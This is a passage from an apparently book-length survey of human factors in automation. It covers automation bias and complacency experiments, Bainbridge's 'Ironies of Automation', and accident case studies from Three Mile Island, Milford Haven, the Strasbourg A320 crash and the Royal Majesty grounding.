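The students' own estimates fit poorly with the usual explanation for such errors, which is too much trust in the aid. On average they thought it had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent, yet they still followed it. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both omission (r = 0.44) and commission (r = 0.66). These correlations cannot show which came first, since the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards and may have been explaining what they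 had just done. But people can hand responsibility for a task to an aid they believe is fallible.

### Warnings, training and a second person

In a second experiment, Skitka tested three obvious remedies: telling people to check, reminding them, and giving them a partner. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another that they had to. A third group was also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

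Nothing reduced omissions, which averaged 1.85 of 6 across the whole experiment. Commission errors responded to one measure only:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students given the third kind of training made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the first. This is a useful reduction, but they still obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training did not help with omissions. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment, which a trained person can treat as a cue to look at the gauge. Without such a cue, people can avoid omissions only by continuing to scan.

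The result for pairs is more surprising. If each person misses 31 per cent of unannounced events and their lapses are independent, the pair should miss only about 10 per cent. The average number missed would then fall from 1.85 to about 0.6, and an experiment with 96 crews should have detected a change that large. The lapses evidently were not independent. Each pair shared one screen and one aid, and neither person had a prompt when the aid was silent. The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment does not show how much a partner with no other duties would help, though few employers would pay for one.

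*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. Skitka's findings support the claim that such measures cannot prevent the bias, but not that they cannot reduce it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to how designers frame the problem. They argue that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault of attitude, which makes training or a new procedure look like the natural answer, when some of the causes lie elsewhere.

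### A better machine with a worse watcher

If people watch less closely as a machine improves, some of the improvement is lost. The number of failures that get past both machine and person is

failures that get through = machine failures × (1 − share that the person catches)

Suppose one machine fails once in 100 operations and the person watching it catches 82 per cent of the failures, while a better machine fails once in 1,000 and the person watching it catches 33 per cent. These catch rates are only illustrative. They come from the 1993 experiment, in which Parasuraman and colleagues varied the pattern of failures on monitors far less reliable than either of these machines. Nobody has shown that a tenfold gain in reliability lowers the catch rate from 82 to 33 per cent.

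| Machine | Failures per 1,000 operations | Share caught | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100 | 10 | 82% | 1.8 |
| Fails once in 200 | 5 | 33% | 3.35 |
| Fails once in 1,000 | 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Fails once in 1,000, nobody watching | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |

The machine that fails once in 1,000 operations is safer overall, even though the person watching it catches a smaller share of its failures. It would be safer with nobody watching than the less reliable machine is with its watcher. But although the machine fails one-tenth as often, uncaught failures fall by less than a factor of three. An engineer who assumed that people would still catch 82 per cent of failures would predict 0.18 uncaught failures per 1,000 operations, when the real figure would be nearly four times that.

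In the second row, the machine is twice as reliable as the old one, but people catch a smaller share of its failures, so almost twice as many get through. At these catch rates, the machine must become about 3.7 times as reliable before the machine and its supervisor together are any safer. Modest improvements could therefore do more harm than large ones if monitoring worsens after only a small gain in reliability. The calculation treats every failure as equally serious and leaves out any extra use people make of a machine because it has improved.

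Pooled results are similar. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies of diagnostic aids in 2007 and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no aid. That threshold allows somewhat more errors than the one in five from Skitka's students. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as machines took over more of a job, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the machine failed.

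### Whether complacency explains anything

The word "complacency" appeared in accident reports long before psychologists measured it. In NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports from pilots, it means "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents and human error, call this a folk model because it replaces one label with another. When an officer misses a failed instrument, as the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did in 1995, investigators who blame complacency have no evidence of it except that the officer missed the instrument. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong, and it tends to end the inquiry before investigators ask more useful questions about the display or the workload.

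This objection is hard to answer when it is raised against the accident reports. It has less force against the experiments, which measure complacency as a difference between groups who face the same gauges. If people with the constant monitor had caught as many failures as the rest, the hypothesis would have failed. The experiments still don't reveal a state of mind, and attempts to find a complacent personality have produced ambiguous results. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring. The students' complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The first questionnaire may therefore have been measuring absent-mindedness as much as any attitude to machines.

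Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki asked how often people should have checked. Even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. In Skitka's task, for example, a gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. A student who glanced at it every ten seconds would catch every event, and one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch a third. A catch rate of 33 per cent could therefore come from a disciplined student who checked the gauge at regular intervals while also watching the joystick task.

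A simple model shows how the best rate depends on the machine. Suppose each check costs *c* in lost attention to other work, the machine fails λ times a minute, and each minute of unnoticed failure costs *h*. A person who checks every *T* minutes notices a failure after *T*/2 minutes on average, so the cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*))

If the machine fails a hundredth as often, the person should check it a tenth as often. The total time spent in unnoticed failure then falls with the square root of the failure rate, so a machine that fails a tenth as often reduces that time by a factor of only about 3.2. This is close to the gain in the illustration above, even though the person here checks as often as they should. Diminishing returns from a better machine therefore do not prove complacency.

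Part of the 1993 result still holds despite this argument. On any sensible rule, the people whose monitor missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions should have checked most often, since they had the most failures to catch. Yet they did worse than people whose monitor was better on average, and a low failure rate cannot justify that. The experiment did not specify how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a lapse in steering, so it cannot show exactly how much checking would have been enough. Counting the malfunctions people miss is also a poor way to measure checking, and recording where they look is better.

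Several later authors doubt that the behavior of students at a desktop computer predicts that of trained operators, because the students have only an hour or two of experience and nothing at stake. De Waard and colleagues faced similar questions about their drivers and defended the use of a simulator in a published reply to comments. According to the 2010 review, however, experts also show both complacency and automation bias. Gawron describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. The radar observers were also trained, and the air force noticed their trouble on combat patrols before Mackworth built his clock.

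Evidence from ordinary flying supports the emphasis on competing tasks. Gawron describes how Jones and Endsley analyzed 143 incidents that pilots and others reported between 1986 and 1992. The largest problem was failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Voluntary reports are a biased sample, because people cannot report what they never noticed. Still, crews distracted by another task resemble the students with three tasks more than the self-satisfied pilot of the folk model.

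Applying the percentages to real workplaces is riskier. Laboratory failures come minutes apart, and a plant operator may wait years for one, so the catch rate at work could be lower than 33 per cent. It could also be higher where a failure sounds an alarm. The experiments also made failures easier to detect, because a person who looked at the right gauge could see that something was wrong. Skitka even guaranteed that the gauges were accurate. A silent failure may not show on any gauge.

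## The process control room and Three Mile Island

Operators in a refinery or power station usually work in a room from which they cannot see the process. They see temperatures, pressures, levels and flows on panels or screens, while automatic controllers, often hundreds of them, hold these values near their targets. On an ordinary shift the operators adjust a few targets, log readings, send someone out to look at a pump, and otherwise watch. Many plants automate normal running and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people, so operators are busiest when the process is unsteady.

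The best-known analysis of this job is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London who had studied process operators since the late 1960s. Bainbridge counts the job among the worst types of work, "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

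### Moving a process to a new level

In 1974 Elwyn Edwards and Frank Lees edited a collection of research on process operators. According to Bainbridge, several of its studies compared how experienced and inexperienced operators move a process from one steady level to another (a step change). An experienced operator takes as few actions as possible, and the process moves smoothly and quickly to the new level. With an inexperienced operator, the process swings above and below the target.

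Suppose an operator has to warm a tank by 10 °C. Each turn of the steam valve adds 1 °C, but the thermometer reading doesn't change for ten minutes, and then it shows the whole effect. An experienced operator opens the valve ten turns and waits. A novice checks the thermometer every five minutes and opens the valve one more turn for each degree the reading is still short.

| Minutes | Novice's valve, in turns | Novice's temperature rise | Experienced operator's temperature rise |
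|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 5 | 20 | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 10 | 20 | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| 15 | 10 | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| 20 | 0 | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| 25 | 0 | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| 30 | 10 | 0 °C | 10 °C |

After half an hour the novice is back at the start, and the cycle repeats as long as the novice follows this rule. This is the same hunting that occurred in the steam engine, with a person in place of the governor. A novice who corrected only half the shortfall each time would overshoot by 2.5 °C and then settle. Experienced operators know how far to turn the valve and how long to wait, so they can act without feedback.

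### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about plants where designers automate as much as they can and keep an operator for emergencies. She concluded that this gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

She begins with designers, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but who still leave them whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them. This argument needs little data because it almost follows from what automating a plant means. She adds that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Figures would help support that claim, but she reports that the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because they were hard to interpret.

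Bainbridge's next premise is that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, this operator may make the process oscillate, and will then find it hard to tell whether the fault or clumsy control is the cause. The studies that Edwards and Lees collected support only part of this, because they compared beginners with experts and did not follow experts through years without practice. Bainbridge cites no evidence for the fading itself. She also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have, but she offers this only as a concern.

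Operators also need a running picture of the plant. Bainbridge, who had studied this picture herself, describes it as a set of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out from the readings. She notes that manual operators may come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has to act without it. Her evidence describes how operators work but does not measure how much worse they do without the picture. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had already found more directly that people detect failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an automatic one.

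Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. Bainbridge cites no study for this, but it follows from how feedback works. Suppose a controller keeps a tank full by adjusting an inlet valve that is normally 60 per cent open, and a slowly growing leak means the valve has to open by another percentage point every hour. The level looks normal for 40 hours. Then the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator has to deal with a large leak.

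A Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco later nearly crashed in this way. Strauch recounts the incident in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review with the same title as Bainbridge's paper. One of the plane's four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected. The plane went into a steep spiral dive before the crew regained control. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor for unusual movements as well as wrong values, and that it fail obviously.

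Her last premise is that the human monitor who must check the computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions.

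This argument also rests on reasoning, and it goes slightly too far. People can often recognise a bad result that they could not have prevented, as when a tank overflows. The argument is strongest when the effects of a bad decision take a long time to appear. If a person must check the details, Bainbridge wants the computer to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Engineers can do that with rules they write, but a learned policy may have no readable rules for them to slow down.

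She bases her claim that people cannot watch for rare events on Mackworth's clock experiments, but she overstates their results. She calls such monitoring "humanly impossible" after about half an hour, although detection in the experiments had fallen only modestly by then.

Some of the experiments she cites complicate her case. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was a more complex setting. Ephrath also reported a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the aid added to their work. A machine's help therefore seems useful mainly when the person is busy.

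She advised shutting a plant down automatically where that is cheap and simple, letting operators control it by hand for a short time each shift, and providing simulators where manual control is not feasible. Because a very reliable plant gives its operators almost no practice, she thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training.

### Three Mile Island

Bainbridge's paper mentions no particular accident, but Strauch places it in the aftermath of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Investigators had found that operators' errors contributed to the accident, and some managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove the operators altogether. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny conducted the official inquiry and reported in October 1979.

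In a reactor of this type, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. The pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, regulates the pressure. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure rises too far. No instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged the amount of water in the system by the level in the pressurizer.

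The accident began just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down |
| 3 seconds | Pressure in the reactor rises and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop automatically and stop the chain reaction, but the fuel goes on giving off heat |
| 13 seconds | The pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
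| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | The operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 minutes | An operator discovers that two closed valves have been blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and opens them |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because of steam in the water |
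| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators close a second valve in line with the relief valve, and the leak stops |

A lamp on the control panel went out when the relief valve should have closed. This showed only that the electric power holding the valve open was off. The lamp matched the valve's position as long as the valve worked properly, so the operators took the unlit lamp to mean that the valve had closed.

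The crew had other evidence that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200 °F in the pipe below the valve as a sign that it was open, and the pipe reached 285 °F. But that pipe had been running hot for some time because a valve was leaking slightly, so the crew discounted the reading. The instruments for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest, and the printer that listed them fell more than two and a half hours behind.

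The operators' decision to cut the emergency cooling ruined the reactor. As pressure fell, some of the water in the system turned to steam and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. When they saw the level rising, they concluded that there was too much water and throttled the pumps. They should have recognized from the falling pressure that water was escaping.

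Inspections years later showed that about half the core had melted, although little radiation escaped. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. It did not blame the operators alone. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water when the level rose. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received any.

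### How far the accident fits the argument

Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks fits Three Mile Island well. Automatic equipment stopped the chain reaction within eight seconds and started the emergency cooling within two minutes. The operators were left to work out why the pressure was falling while the level was rising, a task nobody had automated.

The fading of skills explains much less. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, and the crew had never practised handling this fault, so they could not have forgotten how. Their training simulator could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure. They applied a well-drilled rule in a situation where it was wrong. This is closer to Bainbridge's warning that simulators cannot prepare people for unforeseen faults, although Davis-Besse had already revealed this one.

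The crew cut the cooling after four and a half minutes, well before anyone could have built up the running picture that Bainbridge describes. But they still had not corrected their mistake two hours later. By one operator's account, the most helpful suggestion, to close the second valve, came from a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift and so had had the least time to build up a picture. The crew had a wrong picture and fitted new readings into it, whereas Bainbridge treats the picture as something an operator either has or lacks.

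Automatic control did little to hide the fault. The important readings changed within minutes, and the lamp, rather than the automation, misled people about the valve.

The accident almost reverses her last premise. The operators did what she says is left to a human monitor, which is to judge whether the machine's action is acceptable. They wrongly decided that it was not. An engineer could reasonably conclude that operators should not be able to switch off emergency cooling so early. But an automatically operated valve had caused the leak, and a person had to stop it.

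### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

Bainbridge wanted alarms to monitor the process, but she also warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Alarm floods happen because engineers usually set each alarm with one fault in mind. If a pump stops, its own alarm sounds. Then the flow downstream falls below its limit, one tank empties, another overfills and a heater gets too hot, and each of these sets off another alarm. Every alarm is correct and would be useful alone.

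On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. The operators shut down most of the affected units but kept the cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. A valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's vessels had closed, although the control system showed it as open, so for several hours the plant pumped in liquid that could not leave. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not built to carry it. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out, and the cloud exploded and injured 26 people.

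As at Three Mile Island, the display showed the wrong position for a valve, and the operators received so many alarms that they could not find the mistake. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours. In the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had needed ten seconds to read and understand an alarm, they could have dealt with fewer than half, even if they had done nothing else.

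The alarms were only one cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have found the closed valve, but an early shutdown would have made finding it much less urgent.

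In 1999 EEMUA, an association of British equipment users, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's two main targets. An operator should receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven alarms came at about 25 times the limit for a major upset. Elsewhere, investigators from the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 allowed under the steady-running target.

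HSE also asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. That rule may matter more than the numerical targets, because it gives engineers a reason to delete any alarm the operator can do nothing about. An international standard followed, and HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* lists the 2015 British edition as good practice.

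There is little evidence that all this has helped. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, 2000) reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them less successful than people had expected. It suggests that removing alarms also removes information. An alarm that requires no action may still show an operator that a tank has started to fill, and so help keep the running picture up to date. The paper appeared only a year after the EEMUA guide, so it assesses earlier attempts, not the guide's targets. But it suggests that an engineer who deletes an alarm should show the same information somewhere less intrusive.

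Many plants have not met the targets, either. Human Factors 101 says that they would be a challenge for many hazardous sites. Progress is also hard to measure. In a student engineering report, Hills compared two companies' alarm records with the standards and found that alarms which repeat very often distort the figures. A plant could greatly improve its average by silencing one chattering sensor, without making a flood of alarms any easier to handle.

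Operators can also misread alarms that they have plenty of time to study, and meeting the target for alarm rates would not correct that kind of error. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch, who took part in the US investigation, writes that the operators blamed a gap in the column of oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. The remedy for such a gap is to pump harder, and they did so twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same explanation. The operators learned of the break after 17 hours, when an employee at the site told them. By then more than 800,000 gallons had spilled.

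### Whether the ironies remain

Strauch concludes that Bainbridge's ironies are still unresolved and will probably remain so as long as designers cannot promise a system without faults. His best example of the problems she described when operators take over from automation is an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and staff captain gave the automatic steering system unsuitable settings and then left the bridge. When the ship began to make wide turns, the second mate followed his training and took the wheel. His corrections made each swing larger than the last, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Bainbridge had predicted both the oscillation and the operator's difficulty in telling a system fault from his own bad steering.

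One irony he adds is that automation can hide a person's lack of skill as well as cause it. A commuter airline captain who had twice failed flight tests, partly because of poor instrument approaches, later used the autopilot to fly his approaches. He crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 after failing to watch the airspeed, which that autopilot did not control. Another irony is that designers keep adding functions faster than companies can teach them, so an operator may be fully qualified on a system without understanding parts of it.

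These cases show that the failures Bainbridge described happen, but not how often, because Strauch chose accidents in which operators had failed and did not count the occasions when they stepped in successfully. He acknowledges that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power have become rarer even as automation has spread. In the early 1980s the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, the country's last fatal airline accident involving a passenger jet had been in 2013. He attributes the decline to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation may therefore be worthwhile even if the ironies are permanent.

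In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the whole field's approach to the problem. They argue that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a defect and try to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. But the people who write a procedure can never foresee all the conditions in which others will use it, so those who use it have to adapt. They therefore call variability an "indispensable asset", without which few of those remedies would work.

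Their clearest example comes from a 1996 study of heart surgery. A hospital had introduced a computerised monitor that made it hard for anaesthetists to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, the staff rearranged the screen through a long sequence of steps. They came to call this arrangement the "normal" screen, although the machine never started up that way. Anyone who looked only at the results might have concluded that the design was sound.

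The paper offers an argument but no new measurements, and Three Mile Island supports it only in part. The operators who cut the cooling were following a rule from their training, so stricter obedience to that rule would not have saved the reactor. When the crew closed the second valve, which one of them later called an act of desperation, they were improvising in the way Hollnagel and Dekker value. But the crew had also improvised when they explained away the hot pipe. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", but they do not say how a plant manager should find those limits. Accident reports are a poor guide to them because nobody investigates a shift on which an operator's improvisation kept the plant safe.

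## Mode confusion at Strasbourg and on the Royal Majesty

The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of the reactor. Pilots and ships' officers can also misunderstand the state of the automatic controller, because a modern autopilot has many modes and one setting can mean different things in different modes. The crew has to keep track of the controller's state as well as the aircraft's or the ship's. Investigators blamed this kind of error, with different degrees of confidence, for an airliner crash in 1992 and the grounding of a cruise ship in 1995.

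### From one function to many modes

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands off the controls while his mechanic stood on the wing. A gyroscopic stabiliser kept the aeroplane level. It did nothing else, so the pilot needed to know only whether it was working.

Over the following decades engineers built autopilots that could also hold a heading or an altitude, and later ones that could follow a radio beam down to a runway. By the 1980s flight computers combined all these functions and others. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a typical arrangement in which each pilot has a keyboard for entering the route, and a separate panel has knobs for setting speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed. The computer follows the number set with a knob only if the matching mode is active. Abbreviations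 on the main flight display show which modes are active.

Some modes change without a command from the pilot. On the Airbus A320, the autopilot switches to an altitude-capture mode as the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot selected. It may also change mode to protect the aircraft. With the flaps at their second setting, for example, it abandons a selected vertical speed if the airspeed reaches 204 knots.

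The psychologist Earl Wiener and the NASA researcher Renwick Curry anticipated such cockpits in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). They doubted that automating a function always makes flying safer, and suspected that cockpits might already have more automation than was best. The later fall in US airline accidents gives that suspicion little support.

Wiener and Curry warned of what they called a primary/backup inversion. A crew checks something itself and has an alarm as a backup, but the alarm works so well that the crew stops checking, and the alarm becomes the only defence. Suppose the crew's check and the alarm each miss one wrong setting in 100. If their misses are independent, one wrong setting in 10,000 gets past both, but this rises to one in 100 once the crew stops checking. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off near Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew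 had apparently left the check to a warning system, which never sounded.

### The descent at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a busy and awkward arrival. The captain had planned to approach the airport from the north-east using a radio glide path, then circle round to land in the opposite direction. The air traffic controller expected a direct approach from the south-west, and neither realised that the other had a different plan until the aircraft was nearly overhead. To avoid a delay, the captain accepted the south-western approach, which had no radio glide path. The controller guided the aircraft by radar, but it turned too tightly and ended up to the left of the approach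 line.

The chart gave the slope of the descent as 5.5 per cent, which the captain had converted to 3.3 degrees in his briefing (the correct figure is about 3.15). The A320's autopilot could fly a descent in two ways. In flight-path-angle mode the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical-speed mode a rate in feet per minute. The pilot set both with the same knob and read both in the same window. The window left off the last two zeros of a rate, so an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

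For a given angle, the rate of descent depends on the speed over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts established by the investigation* (1993), the aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when the proper rate was about 800, and the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 875 feet a minute. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute is nearly four times as fast, and its angle at that speed is about 12 degrees.

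| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins from about 5,000 feet |
| 44 | The rate of descent passes 1,000 feet a minute |
| About 40 | The vertical-speed indicator turns amber |
| 28 | The captain sees that the airspeed is too high and extends the air brakes |
| 27 | The co-pilot mentions the height at which they should pass the next radio beacon |
| 16 | The captain says they will have to watch that the aircraft doesn't descend |
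| 14 | The co-pilot remarks that they are nearing the approach line |
| 1 | An automatic voice announces a height of 200 feet |

The aircraft hit a wooded mountain at 2,620 feet, and 87 people died. If it had descended at 875 feet a minute, it would have lost at most 850 feet in the same time and would still have been about 1,500 feet above the point of impact.

Both pilots were attending to the aircraft's sideways position. The captain treated the rising airspeed as a problem in itself. The air brakes were a reasonable remedy for it, but he did not ask why the aircraft was speeding up with its engines at idle. He had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. The report mentions that accidents are most numerous among pilots with about 250 hours on a type, but this count does not allow for how many hours pilots fly at each stage of their experience, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

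The investigators also criticised the controls. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that named the mode. The mode button was some distance from the knob, so a distracted pilot could easily turn the knob without pressing the button first. An identical button next to the knob changed the altitude display to metres. Air Inter's pilots learned to set a value on the panel and then confirm it on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected angle or vertical speed. The vertical-speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, so at 3,300 the crew had to read the excess from two small digits.

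### How sure the investigators were

Many retellings present the confusion of 3.3 with 33 as an established fact. The Commission of Investigation concluded that it could not identify any scenario with certainty. It kept three:

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The crew wanted 3.3 degrees and believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to change mode or had pressed the wrong button | Quite probable |
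| The crew meant to use vertical-speed mode, but the captain mechanically dialled the "33" he remembered from his briefing | Quite probable |
| The crew did everything correctly, but the mode button or the panel's electronics failed | Not very probable |

Only the first of these is strictly mode confusion, because in the second the captain knew the mode but forgot what the number meant. *Airbus A320-111*, a web page by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that the investigators thought it "highly probable" that the crew had selected the wrong mode by accident. The investigators' own wording is weaker.

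The evidence for human error of some kind was circumstantial but fairly good. A pilot who turned the knob roughly, intending to refine the value later, could also set a very high rate, since one full turn amounts to 3,200 feet a minute. But it would be a coincidence for a rough turn to stop on exactly the digits in the briefing. Incident reports suggested that A320 crews made a mode error and left it uncorrected for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. Investigators had found only one panel that could corrupt a selected value, eight months after the accident, when A320s had flown about a million hours. On those figures, the mode error was about ten times as common as the fault. This counts against an electronic fault but doesn't help decide between the first two hypotheses.

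The investigators could not show that the panel's design had caused this crew's error, and they acknowledged that their criteria for judging the design were partly subjective. They relied instead on the number of similar errors that pilots made in A320 training.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. Late the next evening it ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

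A satellite receiver supplied the ship's position to the autopilot. Its aerial cable ran across a part of the ship where people sometimes walked, and about 52 minutes after departure the connection had separated enough for the receiver to lose the satellites. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which calculates position from the last known position and the ship's compass heading and speed. The calculation left out the sideways push of wind and current, so the ship drifted slowly west while the receiver showed the ship on course.

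The mode went unnoticed for about 33½ hours. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours seems to count from departure.) In that time the ship drifted 17 miles off course, an average of half a knot. Its average speed was nearly 19 knots according to its records, so its true path differed from the intended one by only about a degree and a half. At a steady rate, the error would have been half a mile after an hour and 12 miles after a day.

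The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room behind the bridge, so officers at the central console could not see the letters and probably could not hear the chirp. The installers had not connected the receiver's switch for an external alarm. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. Every hour they went to the receiver to copy the displayed position onto the chart, apparently without reading the letters next to the numbers.

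Two design decisions, each sensible in isolation, kept the autopilot from detecting the change. The receiver marked dead-reckoned positions as invalid in its output. The autopilot's manufacturer expected a receiver that had lost the satellite signal to send blanks or a frozen position, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The autopilot went on displaying the positions as before.

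It continually compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed sensor, the two positions agreed almost perfectly. Like the lapses of Skitka's paired students, who shared one screen and one aid, the two positions were not independent.

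When the satellite signal had failed on previous voyages, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so the crew had learned to treat silence as a sign that the position was good. The NTSB identified this as the inversion that Wiener and Curry had described. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble, but the officers had come to depend only on the alarm, which was the backup.

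### The cues the officers explained away

The ship had a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, which used stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe, because the satellite receiver should have been wrong by about 14 miles by then, and Loran-C gave the correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems.

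| Time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar echo appears where the chief officer expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He takes it for that buoy, although glare from the setting sun stops him from seeing it |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat tries to radio a cruise ship and gives a position far from the lanes | Nobody on the bridge acts on it |
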